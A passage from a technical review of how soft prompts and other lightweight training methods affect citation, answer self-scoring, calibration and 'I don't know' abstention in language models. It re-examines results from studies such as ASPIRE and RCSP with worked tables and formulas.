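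Training on citations can also harm the answers. Yu and colleagues found that after ordinary training, answers were less correct when the training examples contained citations. Similarly, the extracts in the table improved citations but nearly halved correctness.

### What could carry over to a soft prompt

The results for written instructions are the safest guide to how well a soft prompt will perform, because the embeddings of any instruction are a possible soft prompt. A developer can start from a good instruction to cite, as SPRING's training started from an instruction to answer briefly, and then adjust its embeddings. A well-trained soft prompt should therefore do at least as well as the instruction on questions like those in its training set. Any gain over the instruction seems most likely in answers that draw on several documents.

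IBM's arrangement would also suit a soft prompt. The frozen model could write its answer without the soft prompt, and the developer would attach the trained vectors only for a second pass that adds citations, so training on citations couldn't damage the answer. IBM's numbered sentences and synthetic examples would work without change. It is uncertain whether a soft prompt could match the adapter. In the digit experiments by Petrov and colleagues, a LoRA adapter learned a new counting task that a prefix of the same size could not. Citing is more promising than that task because models with 3 billion parameters or more already do it well when given one source.

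A developer could borrow C2-Cite's extra loss weight on passage numbers, which works whichever parameters are being trained. A soft prompt could not replace the marker embeddings, because they change with every set of documents and a soft prompt is fixed. Nor could it replace the trained comparison between answer and passages. For Llama 3 8B, $W_c$ alone has about 100 times as many parameters as a 40-vector prompt. Vectors computed from each document, as in ShiftRAG, would be a closer substitute than a fixed soft prompt.

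A direct test would take fairly little compute. It would train a soft prompt and a LoRA adapter on the same examples, with the passages shuffled, and compare both with the written instruction used to initialize the soft prompt. Separate counts of how often a citation marker appears and how often it names the right passage would show whether the soft prompt makes the model cite its sources or only add brackets.

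## Trained prompts that score the model's own answers

A model can cite a relevant passage and still answer wrongly, so a system that abstains needs to estimate whether each answer is right. A trained prompt can provide that estimate as a score without changing the answer, and the developer can later adjust the threshold for abstaining without retraining. In *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023) built such a system, ASPIRE, and tested it on question answering.

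### One prompt to answer, another to judge

ASPIRE trains two soft prompts of 50 vectors each for a frozen model. The first goes before the question, is trained on the task in the usual way and then stays fixed.

With the first prompt in place, the model generates ten likely answers to each training question. A program labels an answer right if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference answer is above 0.9, and wrong otherwise. The training set keeps the reference answer, up to two right generated answers and up to ten wrong ones. The wrong answers are useful because they are mistakes this model is likely to make.

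The second prompt goes after the answer, so the model reads the first prompt $P_1$, the question $X$, the answer $\hat{Y}$ and the second prompt $P_2$, in that order. Training adjusts only $P_2$, to make the next word "correct" after right answers and "wrong" after wrong ones:

$$\mathcal{L}(P_2) = -\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{right answers}} \log p(\text{correct} \mid P_1, X, \hat{Y}, P_2) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{wrong answers}} \log p(\text{wrong} \mid P_1, X, \hat{Y}, P_2)$$

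The model generates text from left to right, so vectors placed after the answer can't alter it. Scoring also takes little extra compute, because the model can reuse its earlier processing of the question and answer.

The final score combines two numbers. One is the answer's likelihood per token, $f$, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. An answer whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 would have $f = 0.216^{1/3} = 0.6$. The other is the self-score $s$, the probability of "correct" divided by the combined probability of "correct" and "wrong". The selection score is

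$$g = (1-\alpha)\log f + \alpha \log s$$

Chen, Yoon and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.25, which gives the likelihood three times the weight of the self-score. Here are two invented answers to different questions:

| Answer | Likelihood $f$ | Self-score $s$ | $0.75\log f$ | $0.25\log s$ | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.38 | −0.03 | −0.41 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.17 | −0.30 | −0.47 |

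The second answer would rank higher on likelihood alone. With the self-score included, a threshold of −0.44 would show the first answer and withhold the second.

### ASPIRE's results

The tests used CoQA and SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage, and TriviaQA, where the model answers from memory. The main model was OPT-2.7B, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. Every method in the table scored the same answers, which the model gave using the first prompt. Semantic entropy, the strongest earlier method on CoQA and SQuAD, samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. The table gives AUROC, where 50% is chance.

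| Scoring method | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the answer | 74.2% | 81.7% | 75.7% |
| Predictive entropy | 72.9% | 82.2% | 75.6% |
| Semantic entropy | 74.6% | 81.6% | 76.5% |
| Written prompt, "Self-eval" | 50.8% | 56.0% | 57.0% |
| Written prompt, "P(True)" | 51.0% | 56.3% | 49.5% |
| ASPIRE | 80.3% | 84.4% | 82.6% |

ASPIRE beat the best alternative by about six points on the two datasets with passages and by two on TriviaQA. It also scored highest on all three datasets with GPT2-XL, a smaller and older model.

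The practical benefit of ASPIRE's scoring looks smaller when measured by AUACC, the average accuracy of the shown answers as coverage rises from the single best-scored answer to all of them. On CoQA, the original model with semantic entropy scored 76.3%. The first prompt, which raised plain accuracy from 60.7% to 80.5%, raised AUACC to 91.2%, and ASPIRE's scoring raised it to 92.6%. So about nine-tenths of the AUACC improvement came from the better answers the first prompt produced.

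The written prompts ranked answers little better than chance, but OPT and GPT-2 are a poor test of them. Both are old models trained to continue text, not to follow instructions. Chen, Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts, taken from Kadavath and colleagues, may suit only the models used in that earlier work. They also tried the prompts on OPT-30B, got AUROCs of 46 to 57%, and concluded that written self-evaluation doesn't work even in high-capacity models. That conclusion is too broad, because OPT-30B wasn't trained to follow instructions either.

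*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models are overconfident when they rate their own answers, and less so when the answer appears as text from the user. A fair test of a trained scoring prompt on a current model would compare it with a written prompt that presents the answer as the user's text.

Varying $\alpha$ shows how much each part of the score contributes. These are AUROCs for OPT-2.7B:

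| $\alpha$ | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (likelihood only) | 74.2% | 81.7% | 75.7% |
| 0.25 | 80.3% | 84.4% | 82.6% |
| 0.5 | 80.2% | 84.3% | 82.2% |
| 0.75 | 78.4% | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| 1 (self-score only) | 76.1% | 76.4% | 79.5% |

The combination beat either part alone on every dataset, so the self-score adds information that the likelihood lacks. The self-score alone beat the likelihood on the two datasets with passages but was five points worse on TriviaQA, possibly because the second prompt learned to check answers against a passage and TriviaQA has none. The value of 0.25 was chosen on TriviaQA validation data, so the gains on the other two datasets didn't come from tuning it on them.

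The second prompt also needs many examples. The first row below gives the untrained model's best AUROC with either kind of entropy.

| Training examples | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 78.9% | 68.4% |
| 1,000 | 67.0% | 79.0% | 71.4% |
| 2,000 | 73.7% | 79.2% | 75.7% |
| 10,000 | 78.3% | 83.1% | 79.5% |
| 50,000 | 80.3% | 84.4% | 82.6% |

Chen, Yoon and colleagues emphasise that 2,000 examples were enough to beat the untrained baselines. The margin was comfortable for AUACC, but on TriviaQA it was only 0.3 points for AUROC. With 1,000 examples, the scores on CoQA were worse than the untrained model's.

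The second prompt may draw on the model's own uncertainty, or it may only learn what wrong answers look like. In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether their own answers were right. This sharply reduced confidence in wrong answers, but a separate model trained on the same labels did about as well. They concluded that the improvement came from the labelled examples rather than from self-checking. ASPIRE's baselines didn't include a separate scorer trained on its labels, so its advantage might also come from the labelled examples.

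### Turning a ranking into a probability

ASPIRE's self-scores rank answers well, but a score of 0.8 probably does not correspond to an 80% chance of being right. The training loss gives right and wrong answers equal total weight, whatever the model's real accuracy, so a perfectly trained prompt would score each answer as if half of all answers were right.

Under that assumption, a score of 0.8 means that an answer like this is four times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. The actual chance of being right also depends on how often the model is right overall:

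| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Odds of being right | Odds after a score of 0.8 | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 80.5% | 4.1 to 1 | 16.5 to 1 | 94% |
| TriviaQA | 29.2% | 0.41 to 1 | 1.65 to 1 | 62% |

The real figures would differ, because the training answers are not a typical sample of the model's answers in use. But the same score can correspond to quite different probabilities of a correct answer on different datasets, even if it ranks answers well on both. The selection score is even further from a probability, because it combines the self-score with a per-token likelihood.

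A good ranking is enough if staff can check only the 30% of answers most likely to be wrong. If the system has to keep its error rate below 20%, it needs calibrated scores or a set of labelled questions for finding the right threshold. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, argue that training for selective prediction should reward the ranking directly, because good calibration does not guarantee a good ranking. Their reinforcement-learning method ranks a batch of answers by the model's stated confidence and gives the confident ones more weight. In a batch of five, the most confident answer gains 2.28 points if right and loses 2.28 if wrong, while the least confident gains or loses only 0.2. They report that this gives a better trade-off between risk and coverage than rewarding calibration.

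Rescaling can correct a model's confidence scores on average but still leave high scores on wrong answers. Chen, Yuan and colleagues fully fine-tuned a small T5 model on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Rescaling the model's scores with a single fitted number reduced its calibration error from 8.4% to 2.8%, but its average confidence in wrong answers was still 74%. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult version of the task, the rescaled model's average confidence was 75% and its accuracy only 31%.

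### Calibration error after prompt and prefix tuning

Few studies have measured calibration error under prompt or prefix tuning. He, Chen and Zhu (2023) make the clearest comparison in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, using RoBERTa-base, a small model that classifies text. For each of three pairs of datasets, they trained the model on one dataset and tested it on both. The datasets in each pair share a task but contain different kinds of text.

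| Dataset | Used in training | Error, full fine-tuning | Error, prefix tuning | Error, LoRA | Accuracy change with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Yes | 2.2% | 1.7% | 1.3% | −2.8 points |
| MNLI | No | 4.1% | 1.5% | 1.7% | −3.8 |
| QQP | Yes | 2.4% | 1.5% | 1.1% | −3.6 |
| TwitterPPDB | No | 10.1% | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.9 |
| SWAG | Yes | 1.4% | 4.2% | 5.1% | −3.3 |
| HellaSWAG | No | 8.8% | 5.8% | 4.4% | −0.1 |

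Prefix tuning had a lower calibration error than full fine-tuning on five of the six datasets, but it was somewhat less accurate. On the sixth, SWAG, its calibration error was three times as high. LoRA followed the same pattern, with an average calibration error of 3.7%, compared with 3.8% for prefix tuning and 4.8% for full fine-tuning. Any benefit therefore seems to come from leaving the original weights unchanged rather than from anything specific to prefixes.

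He, Chen and Zhu attribute the benefit to preserving features that the model learned in its original training. RoBERTa was fairly well calibrated at guessing missing words, and full fine-tuning distorts the features behind that ability. A simpler explanation is that the lighter methods fit the training data less closely. Chen, Yuan and colleagues found that as models fitted their training data better, their confidence in both right and wrong answers kept rising, even after accuracy levelled off. Their experiments included soft prompts of 1 to 50 vectors on T5, but they present those results only as curves.

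More recent work on LoRA makes it doubtful that training fewer parameters reliably improves calibration. *HypeLoRA* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-large and found that LoRA had lower calibration error on two tasks and higher error on two others. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reported a calibration error on SNLI of about 15% with LoRA and 1.8% with full fine-tuning, the reverse of what He, Chen and Zhu found on the same dataset. That result comes from a single training run, and the LoRA models were probably underconfident, with an average confidence of 76 to 80%. The training settings may well affect calibration more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

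*Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent direct test of soft prompts on language models found in a non-exhaustive search. It covers three quantized open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, had worsened calibration in 41 of 48 measurements. The researchers then trained soft prompts on questions, the model's answers and labels marking each answer right or wrong. Calibration error fell in 38 of 48 measurements. For Mistral 7B, the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and correctness) fell by 26 to 44%.

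Most of the exceptions came from Qwen2.5 7B. When it judged its answers with "yes" or "no", a second measure called UBCE rose by 40 to 53%, while the Brier score changed only slightly, between a fall of 15% and a rise of 5%. UBCE is the average absolute gap between confidence and correctness, and it penalises honest uncertainty. Take a model that is right 60% of the time:

| Confidence given to every answer | Expected calibration error | Brier score | UBCE |
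|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The second row has perfect calibration but a worse UBCE, so the rise in Qwen's UBCE may reflect more moderate scores rather than worse calibration. The falls in UBCE elsewhere are ambiguous for the same reason, and both measures can improve just because the ranking improves. The tests also used the same two sources of questions as the training, so they provide little evidence about new subjects.

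The search found no 2026 measurement of calibration error under prompt or prefix tuning on a language model. Some recent work on prompt tuning and calibration covers models that match images with text. Wang et al. (2025) report in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* that keeping the representations of unfamiliar labels from drifting during training can improve calibration on both trained and new labels.

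Written prompts can damage calibration too. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added worked examples to the prompt of LLaMA-30B, an open model. Adding one example raised the calibration error on six of eight datasets. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, one example raised accuracy from 61% to 93% but also raised the calibration error from 8% to 16%. With eight examples, the error fell back to 8%. On CommonsenseQA, the error rose from 5% to 23% with one example and was 29% with eight. Rescaling the model's scores with a single number helped little, but a method that also averaged the rescaled scores within bins reduced the errors considerably. A study of soft prompts should therefore measure the calibration of the written prompt it compares them with.

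### Whether models act on their own confidence

ASPIRE uses a threshold outside the model to decide when to abstain. If models already use internal confidence to decide whether to answer, a trained prompt might only need to strengthen its effect. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether they do, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four answer options each. They first measured each model's confidence in its chosen option, then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining.

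GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second, with an effect about ten times as strong as that of question difficulty, topic or the availability of relevant information. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its rescaled confidence was about 77%. Its confidence also ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 90%.

Even so, GPT-4o made poor use of that ranking. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 90% implies an accuracy of about 94% on the 43.4% of answers with the highest confidence. The prompt may partly explain this gap, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option when all of them had one. But the gap is large, which favours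 systems like ASPIRE that apply the threshold outside the model.

To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 questions where it strongly preferred a real option to abstaining, then subtracted the average over 25 where that preference was weak. Adding the resulting vector to the model's middle layers raised its confidence, and subtracting it lowered it.

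| Steering | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered | Right answers, of all questions | Wrong answers, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% | 20% | 14% |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% | 50% | 43% |

The intervention clearly controls abstention. By their analysis, 67.1% of the effect came from shifting confidence between the real options and the option to abstain, and 26.2% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The first figure is partly circular because their measure of shifted confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, and the model abstains whenever that option is the most probable.

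The experiment is also weaker evidence about the model's confidence in being right than about its willingness to answer. Steering towards low confidence removed about 30 right answers and 29 wrong ones per 100 questions, so the extra abstentions were hardly selective. A prefix might produce a similar shift, since it can also add a bias to the model's activations.

In their last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues stated a confidence threshold in the prompt and found that the models abstained more often when it was higher. This seems to conflict with Moon's finding that smaller models mostly ignore such thresholds, but wording also mattered here. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had no significant effect on Gemma, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They also left out Llama 3.1 70B because it had abstained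 on only 4% of the questions when free to choose.

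## Trained prompts that make a model say it does not know

Siddiqui and colleagues trained a soft prompt to make the model say "I don't know", whereas ASPIRE uses a threshold to decide when to abstain. They call their method Responsible Contrastive Soft Prompting (RCSP) and report that it promotes "responsible abstention", meaning that the model answers what it knows and declines the rest. RCSP is the most direct test of a soft prompt for this purpose, but its results are better evidence that the prompt slightly improved the answers than that it taught the model when to abstain.

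### The loss and its schedule

RCSP's training data include 8,600 questions that each come with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. HaluEval, a set of deliberately convincing hallucinations, supplies 8,000 of them. The other 600 come from TruthfulQA, which collects questions that invite common misconceptions. For each of these questions, the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = (1-\mu)\,\mathrm{CE}(a) + \mu\,\mathrm{CE}(f) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(h) + \beta_c\,\mathrm{KL}$$

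$\mathrm{CE}(y)$ is the usual next-token loss on reply $y$, averaged over its tokens. The three replies are an abstention $a$ such as "I don't know", the factual answer $f$ and the hallucinated answer $h$. Because of the minus sign in front of $\lambda$, training lowers the hallucinated answer's probability. The KL term penalises word probabilities that differ from the frozen model's, much as SynTra's reference term did.

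A second loss covers 27,000 ordinary questions from TriviaQA and is meant to preserve factual recall:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}} = \mathrm{CE}(f) + \beta_u\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Training minimises the sum of the two losses. The value of $\mu$ rises during training, which shifts weight from abstaining to answering. Siddiqui and colleagues wanted the model to learn to abstain instead of hallucinating first, and to learn to answer what it can afterwards. They used different settings for their two models:

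| Setting | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on "I don't know" ($1-\mu$), start to end | 0.6 to 0.1 | 0.6 to 0 |
| Share of training over which it falls | First 60% | First 70% |
| Penalty on the hallucinated answer ($\lambda$) | 1 | 0.7 |
| KL weight, contrastive and utility questions | 1 and 3.8 | 1.2 and 7 |
| Trained vectors | 40 | 128 |

Every contrastive question has "I don't know" as a target, including questions that the model could have answered. A model could still learn to abstain selectively, because it spreads its probability over many answers when it doesn't know the right one. Suppose each reply were a single token and only the first two terms mattered. At Gemma's final setting, the loss would be lowest if the model gave "I don't know" a probability of 0.1 and divided the other 0.9 among possible answers in proportion to how likely each was to be right. A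 model that gives its most probable reply would then abstain only when its best answer had less than about an 11% chance of being right, since $0.9 \times 0.11 \approx 0.1$. It would always abstain at the initial setting and never abstain at Llama's final setting. The final settings therefore train Gemma to answer on very weak evidence and Llama to answer every question. The TriviaQA questions, which never have abstention as a target, push both models further towards answering.

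Of the 1,157,120 parameters trained for Gemma, only 153,600 belong to the soft prompt itself (40 vectors of 3,840 numbers each). The rest exactly matches a small training network that reduces each vector to 128 numbers, transforms those and expands them back to 3,840:

$$40\times 3840 + (3840\times128+128) + (128\times128+128) + (128\times3840+3840) = 1{,}157{,}120$$

As with Li and Liang's auxiliary network, a developer can discard this one after training.

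### RCSP against the base model and an appended instruction

The tests used held-out questions from HaluEval and TruthfulQA, plus three datasets not used in training: WebQuestions (real search queries), MedHallu (medical research) and SimpleQA. GPT-4.1 labelled each reply as hallucinated, an abstention or factual. The main written prompt used as a baseline, called append-idk, added the line "Reply 'I don't know' if you don't know the answer". Another added emotional phrases, and a third told the model to plan before answering. All the questions were open-ended, so an extra answer option could not have inflated the abstention rate.

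Each cell below gives the percentages of hallucinated, abstained and factual replies, in that order. The last column compares RCSP's F-score with the best F-score of any other method, including the two baselines not shown.

| Model and dataset | Base model | Append-idk | RCSP | F-score lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, HaluEval | 58.0 / 4.0 / 38.0 | 54.7 / 9.3 / 36.0 | 55.0 / 6.0 / 39.0 | +1.4 |
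| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 67.7 / 1.4 / 30.9 | 69.6 / 7.4 / 23.0 | 65.9 / 2.8 / 31.3 | +0.7 |
| Gemma, WebQuestions | 40.0 / 5.0 / 55.0 | 39.7 / 6.3 / 54.0 | 37.3 / 6.7 / 56.0 | +1.5 |
| Gemma, MedHallu | 62.0 / 9.0 / 29.0 | 66.7 / 6.7 / 26.7 | 57.7 / 12.7 / 29.7 | +1.3 |
| Gemma, SimpleQA | 87.2 / 3.8 / 9.0 | 85.0 / 6.7 / 8.3 | 86.3 / 3.3 / 10.3 | +1.0 |
| Llama, HaluEval | 59.7 / 6.3 / 34.0 | 60.0 / 4.3 / 35.7 | 60.7 / 1.3 / 38.0 | +1.8 |
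| Llama, TruthfulQA | 76.5 / 1.4 / 22.1 | 73.3 / 6.0 / 20.7 | 71.4 / 3.7 / 24.9 | +3.1 |
| Llama, WebQuestions | 52.0 / 3.0 / 45.0 | 48.0 / 6.3 / 45.7 | 41.3 / 7.0 / 51.7 | +0.8 |
| Llama, MedHallu | 67.3 / 10.7 / 22.0 | 47.3 / 37.3 / 15.3 | 64.3 / 16.7 / 19.0 | −8.0 |
| Llama, SimpleQA | 90.7 / 2.7 / 6.7 | 91.0 / 3.3 / 5.7 | 92.0 / 0.7 / 7.3 | +0.6 |

The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over the questions answered. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones and $a$ abstentions, it is $2c/(2c+2i+a)$. For RCSP on Gemma and HaluEval, that gives

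$$F = \frac{2\times39}{2\times39 + 2\times55 + 6} = \frac{78}{194} = 40.2\%$$

The F-score gives little credit for abstaining. Answering instead of abstaining raises it whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. With an F-score of 40%, a guess raises the score if it is more than 20% likely to be right. On SimpleQA, where scores are around 10%, the threshold is only about 5%. A method can therefore have the best F-score while guessing and hallucinating more, as RCSP did on Llama with HaluEval.

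RCSP had the best F-score in nine of the ten cases, but only by 0.6 to 3.1 points. Siddiqui and colleagues describe samples of 500 questions, or 217 for TruthfulQA, but most of the percentages, such as 54.67%, are possible with 300 questions and not with 500. With 300 questions, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The methods mostly answered the same questions, so the differences between them are more reliable than that standard error suggests. Nine wins out of ten would also be unlikely if all the methods were equally good.

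However, the reported scores suggest that the methods weren't all tested on the same number of questions. On SimpleQA, the base Gemma scores are consistent with 500 questions and RCSP's with 300. On TruthfulQA, the planning baseline's scores are also consistent with 300 questions, although the test set has only 217. Siddiqui and colleagues say they chose the best soft prompt on validation questions, but also that they used one fixed sample per dataset for all methods and hyperparameter runs. If the validation and test questions overlapped, part of RCSP's lead could come from selecting a run that scored best by chance.

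### Whether the abstentions were well chosen

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, distinguish two ways training can reduce wrong answers. A model can answer more questions correctly, or it can get better at withholding answers that would have been wrong. Measuring the second exactly requires comparing the replies to each question before and after training, which RCSP's published totals don't allow, but converting the percentages back to counts gives a rough idea. The Gemma rows below leave out SimpleQA because its sample sizes differ.

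| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 1,117 questions | Base model | 433 | 627 | 57 | 40.8% |
| | Append-idk | 400 | 634 | 83 | 38.7% |
| | RCSP | 442 | 593 | 82 | 42.7% |
| Llama, 1,417 questions | Base model | 371 | 975 | 71 | 27.6% |
| | Append-idk | 352 | 898 | 167 | 28.2% |
| | RCSP | 402 | 930 | 85 | 30.2% |

On Gemma, RCSP produced 34 fewer wrong answers than the base model, with 25 more abstentions and nine more right answers. Declining 25 more questions at random would have lost about ten right answers, so this result is better than chance. On Llama, it produced 45 fewer wrong answers, with 14 more abstentions and 31 more right answers. Most of Llama's gain therefore came from answering more questions correctly, and WebQuestions accounts for 20 of the 31.

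Some answers may have improved only because the model learned the expected format. Gemma, and apparently Llama too, was a pretrained version that hadn't been taught to follow instructions. The judge counted a reply as a hallucination if it was off topic or repeated the question. A soft prompt trained on thousands of short trivia answers could prevent such replies without making the model any better at recognising what it knows.

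Llama's abstentions also changed on the wrong questions. They fell from 6.3% to 1.3% on HaluEval, even though HaluEval supplied most of the training questions with "I don't know" as a target. Many of the lost abstentions may have been unnecessary, since the model got 12 more questions right and only three more wrong. On SimpleQA, however, the base model got more than nine in ten questions wrong, so a model that abstained when it was likely to be wrong would have declined most of them. With RCSP, Llama answered 298 of 300 and got 276 wrong. On MedHallu it abstained 18 more times than the base model, but lost nine right answers along with nine wrong ones. Abstaining at random would have lost fewer right answers, because only about a quarter of the base model's answers were right.

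The appended instruction was a weak baseline. On Gemma, it produced nearly the same number of abstentions as RCSP, but with 42 fewer right answers and 41 more wrong ones. It also did worse than no instruction, which suggests that it mostly disrupted a model not trained to follow it. On Llama, its 80 extra abstentions on MedHallu replaced 60 wrong answers and 20 right ones. The base model's answers had the same three-to-one ratio of wrong to right, so random abstention would have produced the same result. A fairer test would use an instruction-tuned model and the I-CALM prompt.

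The ablations are also weak evidence that RCSP teaches abstention. Siddiqui and colleagues removed parts of the loss and retrained the prompt, but they ran these tests only on Gemma with the 217 TruthfulQA questions.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67 | 147 | 3 |
| Full RCSP | 68 | 143 | 6 |
| Fixed $\mu$ instead of a schedule | 58 | 155 | 4 |
| No KL terms | 60 | 151 | 6 |
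| No utility loss | 67 | 146 | 4 |
| No contrastive loss | 61 | 152 | 4 |

Without the contrastive loss, the training contains no "I don't know", yet the model still abstained on four questions, compared with six for full RCSP. Fixing $\mu$ hurt performance the most, with ten fewer right answers, so the schedule may well help. But full RCSP got only one more question right than the base model, so the ablations mainly show that badly designed versions of the loss make the model worse.

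### Labelling questions by the model's own uncertainty

Alternatively, developers can first test what the model knows, then train it to say "I don't know" only to the questions it can't answer. In R-Tuning, a 2024 method, they ask the model each training question and teach it to decline the ones it got wrong. This requires known answers, and a single wrong reply may be due to chance. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to label the questions without correct answers.

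They sampled ten answers to each question from Llama 3 8B and grouped the answers that meant the same thing. If $n_k$ of the ten answers fall into group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{10}\,\ln\frac{n_k}{10}$$

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. Ten answers that fall into groups of five, three and two by meaning give 1.03, and ten answers with different meanings give 2.30. The training target was "I don't know the answer" when the entropy was above a threshold, and the model's usual answer otherwise. Tjandra and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 2,000 questions from each dataset and tried nine thresholds.

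They measured the results by accuracy-engagement distance, which compares a model with an ideal one that answers everything correctly. With $I$ wrong and $C$ right answers to $D$ questions, it is

$$\mathrm{AED} = \sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (D-C)^2}{2D^2}}$$

Lower is better, and a model that never answers scores 0.71. These are averages across datasets:

| Test | Original model | R-Tuning | Entropy of exact wording | Semantic entropy |
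|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, familiar datasets | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.428 |
| Short answers, new datasets | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.473 |
| Full sentences, familiar datasets | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.364 |
| Full sentences, new datasets | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.406 |

Semantic entropy gave the best score in every row. Entropy over exact wording did badly with full sentences because it counts two phrasings of the same answer as disagreement. Tjandra and colleagues report a reduction of up to 30.1% in hallucination rates, but that figure is how much lower this distance was than with the exact-wording method. Compared with the original model, the distance fell by only 4 to 10%.

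Labelling by uncertainty doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain sensibly on new subjects. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, trained Llama 3 8B on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and also tested it on three other datasets. The table gives correct answers as a percentage of all questions.

| Method | ParaRel (used in training) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
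|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8 | 68.4 | 37.1 | 65.3 |
| R-Tuning | 40.5 | 26.3 | 10.8 | 14.6 |
| Semantic-entropy fine-tuning | 45.9 | 24.0 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| An and Xu's reinforcement learning | 59.4 | 61.7 | 21.7 | 52.4 |

Semantic-entropy fine-tuning lowered the model's score by only about three points on ParaRel. On TriviaQA, the model gave nearly two-thirds fewer correct answers, mostly because it declined questions it had previously answered correctly. Tjandra and colleagues had found a modest improvement on new datasets, possibly because they trained on ordinary questions and chose the threshold with a validation set. The model trained on ParaRel may have learned from its narrow format to treat anything unfamiliar as unknown. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) also describes the risk that abstention fine-tuning can make models too conservative or leave them too ready to hallucinate.

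An and Xu's own method performed better. The model outputs an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as an abstention. In training, the model samples ten answers to each question. It earns a reward for labeling an answer "sure" when at least five of the ten share that answer's meaning, and "unsure" when fewer do. It earns a separate reward for a correct answer. Without this accuracy reward, the model learned to abstain on almost every question, since it could earn the confidence reward by giving unlikely answers and labeling them "unsure". Because the full method also trains the model to answer correctly, some of its advantage comes from better answers rather than better abstention.

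Zhang and colleagues tested how much abstention training adds. They used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three question datasets and no supporting documents. They set a threshold on the untrained model's semantic entropy so that it answered the same share of questions as each trained model. They also trained a version only for accuracy, with no reward for abstaining, and applied a threshold to a confidence score read from its activations. The table gives the average percentage of answers that were wrong.

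| Abstention training | Trained model | Untrained model, same coverage | Accuracy training plus threshold, same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| UCPO (reinforcement learning) | 32.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 |
| TruthRL (reinforcement learning) | 26.9 | 31.3 | 26.0 |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a semantic-entropy threshold applied to the original model without further training. TruthRL, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and scores abstentions as zero, did better than the threshold. On average, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for the threshold. These rates are almost the same, so TruthRL's advantage came from better answers.

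RCSP needs the same comparison. A developer could rank base Gemma's answers by semantic entropy and drop those with the highest entropy until coverage matches RCSP's. If the remaining answers were as accurate as RCSP's, the soft prompt would not have improved the model's ability to abstain. The labelling methods could also be used to train a soft prompt with little change, since the labelled questions don't depend on which parameters the developer trains.

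### A token for not knowing

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a token to the model's vocabulary that means "I don't know" and trained the model to use it on ordinary text, with no question labels. Wherever the model's most probable next token is wrong, part of the training target moves from the right token to the new one. The share that moves is

$$\lambda = \Pi\left(1 - \frac{p(\text{right token})}{p(\text{most probable token})}\right)$$

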